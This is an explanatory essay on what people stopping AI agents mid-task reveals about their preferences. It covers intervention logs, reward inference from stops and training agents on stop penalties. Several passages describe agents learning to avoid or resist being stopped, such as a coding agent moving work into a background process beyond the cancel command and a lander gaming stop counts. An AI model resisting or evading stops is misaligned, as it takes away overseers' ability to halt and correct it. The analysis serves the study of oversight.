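# What stopping an AI agent mid-task reveals about human preferences

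## Ways a person can stop an agent, and what the record shows

Robots, cars with automated steering and programs that write software can act for some time without new instructions, and a person can usually halt them partway through. A stop is any human act that halts an agent before it has finished its task, such as hitting the emergency stop on a robot arm, taking the wheel from a driver-assistance system or canceling a coding agent's run. Engineers count stops to judge how well a machine manages on its own. They also use stops to train machines, since a person who stops a machine presumably objects to something. This raises the questions of what can be inferred from a stop about what the person wants, and whether training on stops makes an agent more likely to avoid or obstruct the next one.

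Any answer has to start from the log, and logs of stops are thinner than one might expect.

### Three stops and their logs

Suppose a robot arm is carrying a wet cup from a sink to a shelf. It swings the cup over a tiled floor, and the operator presses the red stop button. The effect depends on the machine. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam et al., 2026), a survey of robots that learn, lists the three stop categories in the machinery standard IEC 60204-1. A machine may lose power at once, brake under control and then lose power, or brake and keep its power. An emergency stop generally has to end with the power off, which is not always safe because cutting the power can release a load. An operator who expects the gripper to open might therefore let the arm continue over the tiles, so not pressing the button does not clearly show approval.

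A learning system can be trained on very little of this. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) train agents on emergency stops alone. They record four items for each step of a run: the situation, the agent's action, the next situation, and a number that is −1 if the supervisor triggered the stop at that step and 0 otherwise. The run ends at the stop, so the data contain nothing about what the supervisor did next. For the cup, such a record would give the arm's last motion and the step at which it ended. It would not show whether the operator feared for the cup or needed the arm for another job, or whether the cup would have fallen.

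A driver who overrides an assistance system may leave even less of a record. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, covers systems that help with steering and speed while the driver stays responsible. It defines an override as any temporary intervention by the driver using the brakes, transmission, accelerator or steering. Its original text requires manufacturers to report every year how often the system switched itself off, and whether the cause was a failure or a breached operating limit. The required figures don't include how often drivers took over.

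Automated lane keeping, in which the car does the driving within its lane, has stricter rules. UN Regulation 157 requires an on-board recorder that logs each deactivation with the date, the time, the software version and a "reason". The permitted reasons are the off switch, the steering wheel, the accelerator and the brake. The field therefore records which control the driver used, and the entry is the same whether they used it because they saw debris or because they were bored. The entry doesn't have to include the path the car was about to follow or the one the driver chose. The only record of what the driver did next is a later activation, if there was one. The recorded time may be off by a second either way, and a car at 130 km/h covers about 36 metres in a second.

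UNECE's *DSSAD guidance document*, which covers recorders for automated driving more broadly, adds continuous data on the vehicle's motion and sensors when a triggering event such as a collision occurs. A takeover that prevents a crash may therefore leave less data than one that comes too late to prevent it.

Software logs more, though not always what its labels suggest. When Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks permission to run a command and the programmer refuses, the log records the time, the tool, the decision and the source of the decision, but has no field for a motive, according to *Monitoring usage*, Anthropic's documentation for the logs that organisations can export. The source "user_reject" normally means that the programmer chose "No", and "user_abort" that the programmer dismissed the prompt without answering. The log includes the command itself only if someone has switched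 that option on. It also records the time and length of the programmer's next message, but by default not its words.

Even plain log labels can mislead, because their meaning can change between software versions. In sessions run through Anthropic's developer kit, cancelling the run while a permission request is pending is now logged as "user_abort", but versions before 2.1.216 logged it as "user_reject". Those versions also used "user_reject" when the permission request itself failed for technical reasons. An older log can therefore contain refusals that nobody made, and a researcher who pools logs across versions could mistake the change in labelling for a change in programmers' behaviour.

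All three logs omit the reason for the stop and what would have happened without it. The second is harder to supply. When a person stops a machine and no accident follows, the log entry is the same whether the stop prevented an accident or was unnecessary. Gao and colleagues make a similar point about warning systems. An intervention that prevents a failure does not make the preceding alarm false, and identifying false alarms takes independent evidence. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) recommends that designers document interventions and their effects so that people can later judge whether the interventions were appropriate, but that judgement requires the information missing from these logs.

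### Halting, taking over and correcting

From here on, "emergency stop" means a stop that only halts the agent. Pronovost and colleagues say that the signal marks a behaviour that should not continue but does not show what should replace it. When someone presses the stop and the arm freezes above the tiles, the press rules out at most one of the many routes to the shelf.

In a takeover, the person stops the agent and then controls it or does the task themselves. A correction is what the person does or says after the stop. For example, the operator guides the arm back over the counter, or the programmer types that the agent should use the test database. "Intervention" covers all of these.

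An operator can take over a robot arm without demonstrating a useful correction. Yanking the arm away from a colleague's face prevents an injury but doesn't show how to deliver a cup. With the same controls, the operator could regrip the cup and set it on the shelf, which would be worth copying. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) gives the human two roles, preventing harm by taking control and providing a learning target through corrective action. A learner that treats every human movement as a model of good behaviour would learn the yank as well as the regrip.

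### The vocabulary of learning

In machine learning, the agent is whatever picks the actions, here the software that moves the arm. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each situation, for example "with the cup in the gripper and the shelf in view, move in a straight line". A trajectory is the sequence of situations and actions in one run, which here starts at the sink and ends when the cup reaches the shelf or someone presses the red button.

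A reward function is a numerical score for behaviour. Suppose an engineer writes one that awards 10 points for a cup on the shelf and subtracts one point for every second. The true reward function represents what the person wants, and would presumably also subtract many points for a broken cup. The operator knows this, but the engineer forgot to include it. Stops interest researchers largely because they might help bring the written reward function closer to the true one.

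How a learner deals with stops depends partly on whose behaviour it evaluates. Suppose a robot arm can carry a cup straight over the floor in four seconds, for a score of 6, or along the counter in six seconds, for a score of 4. Whenever the arm heads out over the floor, the operator takes over and brings the cup round by hand. That trip takes nine seconds and scores 1.

On-policy learning estimates the value of behaviour as carried out, including overrides. An on-policy learner comes to value the straight route at 1 and the counter at 4, so it keeps to the counter. Off-policy learning estimates the value of the best available behaviour. If it has enough experience of the rest of the straight route, an off-policy learner values that route at 6 and keeps preferring it, however often the operator steps in.

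The on-policy learner has learned nothing about the operator except that takeovers are slow. If a faster operator completed the trip in five seconds, the straight route's score would rise to 5 points, and the arm would go back to swinging the cup over the tiles.

### What a usable record contains

Gao and colleagues say an intervention record should separate the periods when the agent acted alone, when the person was in control, and when the agent resumed. It should include what triggered the takeover, which action the agent proposed, which action the robot executed, and how the run turned out. They also want it to include the cause of termination, any resets, and each handover of control, because a takeover may or may not complete the task.

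A log needs separate entries for the proposed and the executed action because the two differ during a takeover. The policy may call for a motion to the left while the operator moves the arm to the right. If the log merges them, a learner can credit the policy with the operator's skill. A learner can also assign credit wrongly across a whole run. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* describes a robot that begins to lose its grip on an object, so a person has to finish the lift. If the learner then credits every action in the run, it may reinforce the bad grasp. The same paper points to TORL-VLA, a method that Zheng and colleagues tested on real robots. When a run succeeds after an intervention, TORL-VLA does not credit that success to the actions before the takeover.

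Gao and colleagues apply the same strictness to evaluation. In their example, a robot misses a mug, an operator corrects the motion, and the robot finishes the task alone. They still count the run as assisted.

They also want the record to identify what each correction was for, since an agent should learn different things from a protective withdrawal than from a demonstration of how to recover the task. This is the hardest item on the list to record. Sensors can capture the time, the force on the gripper and the path of the arm, but the person has to supply the purpose, or someone has to infer it from the recording afterwards and may get it wrong.

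Even with a good record, different measures of intervention can disagree. *I3L* (2026), a paper on training mobile robots through repeated rounds of human intervention, marks each frame of a run according to whether the person was intervening. These marks can be used to calculate the number of takeovers, the share of frames under human control, and the time under human control. For example, two runs might each last 600 frames, logged at 30 frames a second. In the first, the operator takes over once for 120 frames, which is 20 per cent of the run, or four seconds. In the second, the operator takes over four times for 15 frames each, which totals 10 per cent of the run, or two seconds. The second robot needed more help if we count takeovers, but the first needed more if we measure share of frames or time. An intervention rate therefore means little unless its author says whether it is per step,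 turn, kilometre or task.

### What an agent can learn from a stop

Training on stops can change an agent in three ways. First, the agent may drop the behaviour the person objected to. For example, the arm starts carrying the cup along the counter, and the operator no longer has a reason to press the button.

An agent may instead avoid being stopped without doing what the person wants. Pronovost and colleagues give an example with a simulated lander. A rule standing in for the supervisor halts the lander if it descends too quickly near the ground. A method that trained the lander only to avoid these stops taught it to stay away from the ground, which looks as good as landing if only stops are counted. Another method, which also used the policy the lander had before this training, got it to land.

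An agent may also resist stops by preventing, delaying or ignoring them. For example, a coding agent that earned no reward for cancelled runs in training might learn to launch its work in a background process that the cancel command doesn't reach. Other machines overrule people by design. UNECE allows automated lane keeping systems to delay their own deactivation during an emergency manoeuvre, and to weaken or suppress a driver's input if it is about to cause a collision. Engineers chose that behaviour, and the recorder must log each suppression, whereas resistance that an agent learned in training would not come with such a log entry.

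All three responses can lower the number of stops, so an engineer cannot tell from a falling intervention rate alone which one the agent has learned. Gao and colleagues warn that fewer interventions need not mean improvement if failures increase, and the rate will also fall if the operator stops watching. A lower rate does not always mean less human work, either. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* notes that takeovers can become rarer while people spend more time on demonstrations, outcome labels and audits.

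There are five views of what a stop is, and they differ on what the agent should learn from it. On the first, a stop is a choice that reveals reward, because the person preferred halting the agent to letting it continue. On the second, a stop is a penalty, and the agent should act to incur fewer of them. On the third, it is the start of a demonstration, and the agent should learn from what the person does after taking over. On the fourth, learning should ignore the stop, so that the agent ends up neither seeking nor avoiding interruption. On the fifth, a stop is a reason to defer, since the person may know something that the agent does not.

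## Reading a stop as a choice between halting and continuing

The operator who pressed the red button as the arm swung out over the tiles could have let it continue. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats a stop as a choice between these two options. Given both courses of events, a learner can interpret the press as if the operator had been shown recordings of each and asked which was better.

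This view has several advantages. Without any extra work, an operator who presses the button to protect the cup also gives the arm a reason to behave differently next time. Jeon and colleagues argue that if someone switches a robot off in a panic, the robot should infer that whatever it was about to do has a very low reward. They describe demonstrations, corrections, spoken instructions and even a neat row of shoes by the front door as choices of the same kind, so a learner can combine the evidence from a stop with evidence from almost anything else people do.

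### The halted run and the continued run

A reward function scores trajectories, not button presses, so each option first has to become a trajectory. Jeon and colleagues map the press to a trajectory H, in which the robot does everything it did up to the press and then stays where it is until time runs out. They map doing nothing to a trajectory C, in which the robot carries on as it was going to. They took this pair of options from the off-switch game, a one-move model of a person deciding whether to let a robot act, and extended it to runs of many steps. The probability of a stop is then

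P(stop | r) = exp(β r(H)) / (exp(β r(H)) + exp(β r(C)))

Here r is a candidate reward function, and r(H) and r(C) are the scores it gives the two trajectories. P(stop | r) is the probability that the person stops the robot if r describes what they want. The function exp raises the number e, about 2.718, to the power in the brackets. The rationality coefficient, β, sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, so they stop the robot half the time. As β approaches infinity, the probability that they pick the better option approaches 1, and in that limit a stop means that r(H) is at least as high as r(C). In between, they pick the better option more than half the time but not always, which is why researchers call the model noisily rational, or Boltzmann-rational.

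Jeon and colleagues justify the exponential form by assuming as little as possible. Suppose we know only that a person's choices fall short of the best available reward by some average amount. Many probability distributions fit that fact, and the formula above is the one with the greatest entropy, meaning that it adds no further information. A larger shortfall gives a lower β. This makes the formula a sensible default for a person whose habits we don't know, but the argument isn't evidence that people use stop buttons this way.

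After a stop, the learner revises its beliefs with Bayes' rule:

P(r | stop) = P(stop | r) P(r) / Z

P(r) is the probability the learner assigned to r before the stop, and P(r | stop) is the probability afterwards. Z is the sum of P(stop | r) P(r) over all candidate reward functions, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. If the person lets the robot continue, the learner replaces P(stop | r) with 1 − P(stop | r).

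### A worked example

Suppose halting the arm is worth 0. Under hypothesis A, the operator minds the risk to the cup, so continuing is worth −2. Under hypothesis B, the operator is happy to have the cup on the shelf quickly, so continuing is worth +1. Each hypothesis has a prior probability of 0.5, and β is 1.

If A is true, the probability of a stop is 1 / (1 + exp(−2)), or 0.88. If B is true, it is 1 / (1 + exp(1)), or 0.27. After a stop, the probability of A is 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.27), or about 0.77, since the equal priors cancel. If the arm crosses the floor and nobody stops it, the probability of A falls to about 0.14, because the probability of no stop is 0.12 under A and 0.73 under B.

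One press therefore leaves nearly a one-in-four chance that the operator had no objection to the route. A second press in the same circumstances would raise the probability of A to about 0.91 if the presses are independent given what the operator wants. They may not be independent if the same impatient person made both on the same afternoon.

The result also depends on β, which nobody observes directly. A learner that assumed a β of 5 would move to 0.99 after a single stop. But if the operator's real β is 1 and B is true, they will still press 27 per cent of the time, and each press would make the learner almost certain of the wrong hypothesis. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*. When a person makes a poor choice, the likelihood of the true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed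 β rises. In their simulations, overestimating β did more damage than underestimating it, so they advise erring on the low side or, better, estimating β in a calibration phase, in which people give feedback according to a reward function the learner already knows. They tested this for stops only in simulation, as their seven human participants gave demonstrations and comparisons instead.

### When nobody presses the button

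People usually let an agent carry on, so a learner sees far more non-interventions than stops. *Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) uses both as constraints on the learner's estimates of how good its situations and actions are. On a driving task, the method learned to avoid collisions from about one minute of expert control, or a few hundred samples. *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) makes the same argument about a robot that loads a dishwasher. If the robot's owner watches and chooses not to step in, its actions were presumably good enough.

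In the worked example, silence changed the learner's probability for A more than a stop did, lowering it from 0.5 to 0.14. That calculation assumes an attentive operator. If the operator watches only half the time, the probability of no stop is 0.56 under A and 0.87 under B, because an operator who is looking elsewhere never presses, whatever they want. Silence then lowers the probability of A only to about 0.39. A stop still raises it to 0.77, because inattention halves the probability of a stop under both hypotheses and leaves their ratio unchanged.

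This difference can change what the arm should do. Before any evidence, continuing has an expected value of −0.5. Silence from an attentive operator raises it to about 0.58, which is a good reason to take the same route again. Silence from the half-attentive operator raises it only to about −0.18, so halting would still be better.

Stops that have nothing to do with reward cause the opposite problem. Suppose the operator stops the arm a fifth of the time for unrelated reasons, such as the end of a shift, and otherwise behaves as before. The probability of a stop becomes 0.90 under A and 0.42 under B, and a stop raises the probability of A only to about 0.69. Silence still lowers it to 0.14. A learner therefore can't interpret silence without knowing how often people look away, or interpret stops without knowing how often people stop agents for unrelated reasons.

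If a stop button is a nuisance to press, people will press it less often, and each press is stronger evidence. Korkmaz and Bıyık include a penalty for intervening in their model, so a person steps in only if the benefit is large enough. In the example, suppose the penalty is 1 point because the operator has to restart the arm. A stop then raises A to about 0.86, while silence lowers it only to about 0.23.

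Whether people stay silent can also depend on what they think silence means. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Shaping with Human Teachers*, gave human teachers different verbal instructions and interpreted their silence in different ways, and both changed how useful the data were. According to the survey *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021), the instructions told teachers that the agent would take silence as positive or as negative, and the agent had to interpret silence the same way to perform well. The same applies to stop buttons. If a factory tells its operators to stop the arm only when someone might get hurt, their silence during a clumsy delivery isn't evidence that they liked it.

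### What halting is worth

The value of halting was assumed earlier to be 0, but it can be negative, because in H the robot stays where it was at the moment of the press. Suppose that the true reward function subtracts one point for each second that the cup is above the tiles, and that the operator reacts late, when the arm has been over the tiles for one second and ten seconds remain. Left alone, the arm would spend three more seconds above the tiles and then reach the shelf, for a further −3. If it stays frozen above the tiles, it scores a further −10. If the press is read as a choice of halting over continuing, it is strong evidence that the operator likes having the cup above the tiles, when in fact the operator dislikes it.

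Ghosal and colleagues avoid this by ending the run at the press. In their version, the person chooses among all the possible stopping times, including the end of the run, and each option scores only what the robot did up to that time:

P(t | r) = exp(β r(run up to t)) / sum of exp(β r(run up to k)) for k = 0 to T

Here t is the step at which the person stopped the robot, T is the last step of the planned run, and k ranges over every step at which they could have stopped it. The late press now scores −1 and letting the arm finish scores −4, so the press correctly counts against the tiles. But this version also treats the exact moment of the press as a choice. Stopping the arm before it reached the tiles would have scored 0, so the learner treats the delay as weak evidence that the operator didn't mind the first second, when in fact they were only slow. People may not time their stops precisely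 enough to support this kind of inference, since Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) found in *Q-OIL* that takeovers tend to follow stalled progress rather than single bad actions.

Both versions also leave out the effect of the press on the machine. An operator who knows that the arm will drop the cup when it loses power is choosing between different outcomes from those in the formula.

### What a stop leaves open

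Even a perfectly timed stop from an operator who never makes mistakes tells a learner about only part of the reward function. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* for reward functions that add up weighted features, such as time above the tiles or distance from the shelf. If the person is perfectly rational, a stop means that the weights must give the halted trajectory, H, at least as high a score as the continued one, C. The two trajectories are identical up to the press, so their scores for that part cancel. The comparison therefore depends only on the features of the place where the robot halted and of the steps it would have taken next, all of which belong to the run that the person stopped.

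If the operator presses stop while the arm is above the tiles and heading for the shelf, the press can therefore help us estimate how the operator weighs the tiles against the shelf. It cannot help us estimate the weight on a rug that the arm was never going to cross, but asking the operator to compare this route with one over the rug could.

This result about a single run does not show how much a learner could infer from unlimited stops, because stops on many different runs would involve many different features. Larian and colleagues show that unlimited comparisons would narrow the possibilities at least as far as unlimited stops would, because every stop is itself a comparison between two trajectories. To prove that comparisons would narrow them further, they have to assume that at least one true ranking of two trajectories does not follow from all the possible stops together. This assumption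 seems likely to hold in most settings.

They also measured how informative each type of feedback is, meaning how much it narrows the set of reward functions that still fit. In a small grid world with two features, they drew five pieces of feedback of one type at random and calculated which weightings of the features remained possible. Five demonstrations left the fewest, followed by five comparisons and five corrections, and five stops left the most. The order stayed the same when they repeated this with one to twenty pieces of feedback, using 100 random draws for each number. Additional stops soon added little information because they kept ruling out similar weightings.

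However, Larian and colleagues held the number of pieces of feedback constant rather than the human effort, which favours demonstrations. A single demonstration contains a preferred action for every situation along the way, and someone has to carry out the whole trip to provide it. A stop takes one press, often by a person who would be supervising the robot anyway.

One of Larian and colleagues' own experiments also gave a result more favorable to stops. A simulated robot crosses a grid to reach a goal, and the true reward function weights being on lava at −8, being next to it at −2, distance from the goal at −1 and each step at −0.05. When they drew feedback at random from grids with different layouts, learners trained on stops did better in new grids than learners trained on comparisons. The stops were concentrated at points where the robot was about to enter the lava, which affects the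 score most. Two randomly drawn trajectories rarely differ in whether they touch lava, so many of the comparisons were uninformative.

Stops lost this advantage when an algorithm selected the most useful grids and feedback. Larian and colleagues measured regret, the reward that a robot loses by acting on the learned reward function instead of the true one. Across 50 lava grids, average regret was zero for selected comparisons, corrections and demonstrations, but 0.188 for selected stops. The algorithm also needed stops from 12 grids on average, compared with 5.5 for demonstrations and 7.5 for comparisons. The simulated teacher never made a mistake, so these experiments measure the most that each type of feedback could convey. The earlier lava result still counts in favour of stops, because outside a laboratory nobody selects the feedback, and people tend to stop a machine when they think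 something is at stake.

### Stopping when a correction was possible

So far the operator has had only two options. If they could also have taken hold of the arm and guided it along the counter, their choice to only press the button is also evidence about their preferences. Jeon and colleagues call the choice between types of feedback a meta-choice. They model it as another noisily rational choice, in which people tend to pick the type of feedback that leads to the better outcome.

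Suppose the learner already knows that the operator dislikes the current route, so that continuing is worth −2 and halting is worth 0. The problem may be only the route, in which case guiding the arm along the counter would be worth +1. Or the cup may still be dirty and should not go on the shelf at all, in which case the guided trip would also be worth −2. If the operator has only a stop button, a press is equally likely in both cases, so the learner can't tell them apart. If the operator can also guide the arm, the probability that they only press the button is 0.26 if the route is the problem and 0.79 if the cup is dirty. Seeing a press without a correction then raises the learner's probability that the cup is dirty from 0.5 to about 0.75.

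Jeon and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated grid with lava, where a simulated person could either correct the robot's path or switch it off. In one layout, every possible correction led through lava, so switching off was the best option. A learner that treated the unused corrections as evidence became more confident that lava was bad. In another layout, a correction was best, and the same learner could infer from the unused off switch that reaching the goal was important. This learner had lower regret in new grids than one that ignored the unused option, especially when the simulated people chose carefully between the two types of feedback.

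When the simulated people instead chose at random between stopping and correcting, a learner that assumed they chose deliberately ended up with distorted beliefs and high regret. If people chose with even moderate care, misjudging how careful they were changed the learner's beliefs very little. Jeon and colleagues therefore suggest dropping the assumption of deliberate choice for people who seem bad at making this choice.

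The person may also never have had the option that the learner thinks they rejected. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts because they noticed only the flashy packet. A robot that assumes the shopper also saw the cheaper packet will conclude that they like paying more. In simulations where the robot learned from demonstrations, such errors often made no difference to its behaviour, but in the worst cases it inferred the opposite of what it should have. A learner can make the same mistake with stops. An operator who never learned that the arm can be guided by hand will press the button whether the route is wrong or the cup is dirty, and a learner that assumes they knew will wrongly conclude that the cup is probably dirty.

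### What the person expected the agent to do

The weakest assumption in this account is that the person knows what the agent was about to do. Ghosal and colleagues make this assumption explicit. In their model, the person sees the planned trajectory and then chooses when to stop it, but most operators see only a moving arm. Suppose the arm was about to turn back towards the counter, but the operator expected it to cross the whole floor and stopped it. A learner that compares halting with the planned trajectory will infer that the operator objects to a route they would have been happy with, and it will learn nothing about the crossing they feared. More stops won't fix this if the operator makes the same wrong prediction every time.

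The reply is that the learner should compare halting with what the person expected. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) propose this for human feedback in general. They cite an experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and sometimes approved because they thought it was holding a ball when it was only in front of it. If a learner knows about the mistake, it can still use the approval as evidence that people want the hand to hold the ball. Likewise, a stop is good evidence about the crossing if the learner knows that the operator expected a crossing.

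The formula of Jeon and colleagues can accommodate this because, in its general form, an option can stand for several possible trajectories, and its score is the average of their scores. Suppose the operator thought the arm was equally likely to cross the floor or turn back, and that turning back is worth +1 under either hypothesis. Continuing is then worth −0.5 under A and +1 under B, and a stop raises the probability of A to about 0.70 instead of 0.77.

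Korkmaz and Bıyık built a working system on this principle, although for takeovers rather than emergency stops. In their model, a person decides whether to intervene before seeing the robot's next action. The probability of intervening depends on how much better the person's own action would be than the one they expect from the robot, minus a penalty for intervening. For example, someone who sees a robot moving quickly towards a glass jar at the edge of a counter is likely to step in because they predict a collision, but less likely if the jar is plastic. The system trains two neural networks together, one for the robot's policy and one for what the person expects the robot to do.

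Korkmaz and Bıyık tested the model with ten people who supervised a robot arm as it tried to fit a block through a hole. The model predicted their interventions better than both a rule that always predicts no intervention and a neural network trained on the earlier interventions. This is some evidence that a learner can estimate people's expectations well enough to be useful. However, the participants had watched three runs of the robot beforehand, and Korkmaz and Bıyık used the same runs to initialize their model of the participants' expectations. They also acknowledge assuming that those expectations are accurate. This is easier to accept than assuming that people can see the robot's plan, at least for operators who know the robot well, but it could fail as soon as an update changes the robot's behavior.

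Emergency stops make the problem harder because no correction comes with them. An operator might press stop because they dislike the tiles and expected the arm to cross them, or because they don't mind the tiles but expected the arm to hit a lamp. Lang and Forré show that even with an exact model of how a person forms beliefs, a learner is guaranteed to recover what the person wants only if those beliefs vary enough to cover every combination of features that can occur. For example, if an operator thinks that every fast swing ends above the tiles, their stops will never distinguish a dislike of speed from a dislike of tiles. Lang and Forré also say that nobody can realistically model a person's beliefs precisely, and their proposal for approximating those beliefs with large AI models is still untested.

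Engineers can sometimes avoid the problem by showing people what the agent will do next. When a coding agent displays a command and waits for permission, the programmer knows which action they are refusing, though they may still be wrong about its effects. Korkmaz and Bıyık consider this unrealistic for most robots, because conveying a movement to a person without making it is difficult and slow.

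## Training the agent to avoid being stopped

To interpret a stop as a choice, an agent needs a model of how reliably the operator chooses, how often they look away and what they expected the arm to do. Many engineers skip this model and treat a stop as a penalty. They give the agent −1 for a step that leads to a stop and 0 for every other step, and train it to maximize the total. The agent doesn't need to infer a reward function because the stops already define one.

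Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, defend this approach on the grounds that nobody has to write a reward function for the task or demonstrate it well. Reward functions are hard to write for a job such as unfolding a cloth. Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2024), in *HAIM-DRL*, cite a survey in which 92 per cent of expert practitioners said they designed rewards by trial and error, and 89 per cent said their own design was suboptimal. People are often clumsy when they steer a robot by remote control, but Luo and colleagues argue that for many problems it is easier to notice a mistake than to correct it perfectly. They give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copied the driver would learn to brake hard at the last moment, but a car penalised for the intervention can learn to avoid situations in which anyone has to brake. The method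 only requires that people step in more often when the agent acts badly than when it acts well.

### How a penalty reaches earlier actions

RLIF stands for reinforcement learning via intervention feedback. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to increase a score. The learner estimates the value of each action as the reward for that step plus the discounted value of the best action available next, where discounting means multiplying by a factor slightly below 1.

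Suppose the discount factor is 0.99 and the operator stops the arm as soon as it is above the tiles. The motion that carried the arm there gets a value of −1. If the arm was already moving too fast to turn away, the motion before that gets −0.99, because everything the arm could do next leads to a stop. If the arm could still have turned back towards the counter, that earlier motion has a value of 0. The penalty therefore applies only to motions after which the arm could no longer avoid being stopped.

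The off-policy arm described earlier kept heading for the tiles however often the operator took over, because its score did not include the takeovers. RLIF includes them, so an off-policy learner avoids them too. Luo and colleagues chose an off-policy algorithm because it can reuse old data, including steps when the person had control, without assuming that the person acted well.

### From blocking catastrophes to scoring stops

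Earlier methods penalised stops but kept a reward for the task. In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues had a person watch an agent learn Atari games for four hours and block catastrophic actions. They then trained a second program to imitate the person's decisions to step in. When the catastrophes were simple, this prevented all of them without harming the agent's learning, but Saunders and colleagues estimated that harder environments would require an infeasible amount of human labour. *Prioritized Experience-based Reinforcement Learning with Human Guidance for Autonomous Driving* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) reports that the method also subtracted reward in the scenes where the person had stepped in.

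Ainsworth, Barnes and Srinivasa (2019), in *Mo' States Mo' Problems*, used emergency stops to save training time. A stop ends the run and the agent collects no further reward, which is the largest possible penalty because rewards in their setting are never negative. A robot that has to cross a cluttered room does not need to learn its way around the other rooms, so the supervisor stops it whenever it enters one. The supervisor may also close off places that a good policy sometimes needs, but Ainsworth and colleagues prove a limit on the resulting loss. The best remaining policy falls short of an expert by at most the number of steps in the run multiplied by the sum of the probabilities that the expert would visit each closed-off situation during the run. If a run has 100 steps worth up to one point each and the probabilities sum to 0.02, the loss is at most 2 points. In a simulated grid with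 holes to avoid, agents trained this way learned much faster and gave up little reward.

Spencer and colleagues treated a stop as marking the limit of acceptable behaviour. They also learned from the times when the person didn't stop the agent, and from what the person did after a stop.

For driving, Wu and colleagues subtract 10 points when a person takes over, the same as for a crash. They apply the penalty only to the first moment of the takeover, because the agent shouldn't lose points for what the person does after that. The rest of the score is an ordinary task reward for reaching the goal, avoiding collisions and driving well.

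Wu and colleagues also offer a proof that the penalty does not change which policy is best, provided that the person always intervenes when the next situation would be unacceptable and always judges situations consistently. They concede that this rarely holds, since one person's judgement varies with their physical and mental state and different people disagree. Another problem is that the proof relies on a theorem about penalties that the agent gets back when it leaves the bad situation, whereas in their scheme the agent never gets the penalty back. Suppose one route is worth 10 points under the task reward but always triggers a takeover, while another is worth 5 points and never does. Even if the person is perfectly consistent, the penalty can change the best policy by making the second route better, though this may be what the person wants.

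RLIF took the further step of dropping the task reward, which leaves the stops to define the whole task.

### What RLIF achieved

Luo and colleagues tested RLIF on simulated robots with simulated supervisors of varying skill. A supervisor compared the agent's next action with the one the supervisor would have taken, using an estimate of how well each would turn out. If the supervisor's action was estimated to be better by more than a set margin, the supervisor intervened with a high probability, typically 95 per cent. Otherwise, the probability of intervening was typically 5 per cent.

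The agents often performed far better than their supervisors. On a scale where 100 is the score of a reference expert, a one-legged hopping robot reached 108 under a supervisor that scored about 15 when it controlled the robot itself. HG-DAgger, a method that imitates the supervisor's corrections, reached 25 with the same supervisor. On a two-legged walker, with a supervisor that scored about 20, the agent reached 103 and HG-DAgger reached 12. Luo and colleagues also had a person use a 3D mouse to supervise a real robot arm. The arm learned to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres, and succeeded every time after six rounds of training totalling 20 minutes. It learned to unfold a cloth with 95 per cent success in seven rounds.

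The simulated supervisors controlled the robot badly, but they could be much better at judging the agent's actions because they used a separately trained estimate to do so. Each stop therefore gave the agent some of the information about the task contained in that estimate. When Luo and colleagues made the estimate worse, the agents also did worse. When the weakest supervisor of the walker intervened at random instead, the agent's score fell from 103 to 19.

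The hopper is harder to explain, because it still scored 75 with random interventions from the weakest supervisor. Random stops contain no information about which actions are bad, so the timing of the stops can't explain the whole result, at least on this task. The data that the agent started with may also have helped.

The theory in the same paper also depends on good judgement. Luo and colleagues prove an upper limit on how far an RLIF agent falls short of the best policy. The limit is the smaller of two shortfalls, that of the supervisor's own behaviour and that of the policy they judge by, plus a term that grows with the size of the mistakes they tolerate. The corresponding limit for imitation includes only the shortfall of the supervisor's own behaviour. RLIF therefore has the better guarantee when people judge better than they act, which seems true of many supervisors.

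The signal also takes more work to collect than it seems to. A single press takes almost no effort, but someone has to keep watching in order to make it. *UniIntervene++* (2026) points out that methods of this kind generally still leave the operator to monitor the robot, decide when to step in and produce the corrective action. It proposes handing interventions to a second learning agent.

### Many policies are never stopped

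Pronovost and colleagues give a geometric argument that training an agent to avoid stops works only if the stops happen to rule out nearly everything except good behaviour.

We can describe a policy by how often it takes each action a in each situation s, with later steps counting for less. These frequencies, written d(s, a), give a point in a space with one dimension for each pair of situation and action. The points that some policy can achieve form a polytope, a solid with flat faces and sharp corners.

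Now let φ(s, a) be the probability that the supervisor stops the agent when it takes action a in situation s. The policy's average rate of stops is

I(d) = sum of d(s, a) φ(s, a) over all s and a

The rate of stops is a linear function, so the points with any given rate lie on a flat sheet. If we slide the sheet through the solid in the direction of fewer stops, the last part of the solid it touches is a corner, an edge or a whole face. Pronovost and colleagues call this part the minimal-intervention face. A learner that only counts stops scores every point on this face equally.

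The size of the face depends on the supervisor. If the supervisor stops every action that differs from the best one, the face is a single point, and avoiding stops is the same as doing the task perfectly. If the supervisor steps in only to prevent one bad action in one situation, the face contains an enormous number of policies, many of which may be useless.

Pronovost and colleagues measure informativeness as the largest difference in true reward between any two policies on the face. If the difference is zero, the stops determine everything the person cares about, but if it is large, an agent can avoid stops as well as possible and still do badly. Larian and colleagues asked which reward functions still fit a set of stops, whereas this measure compares the behaviours that still fit and counts only the differences that matter to the person. An engineer can't calculate it for a real task without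 knowing the true reward function, and knowing that would make the stops unnecessary.

### Choosing among the policies that remain

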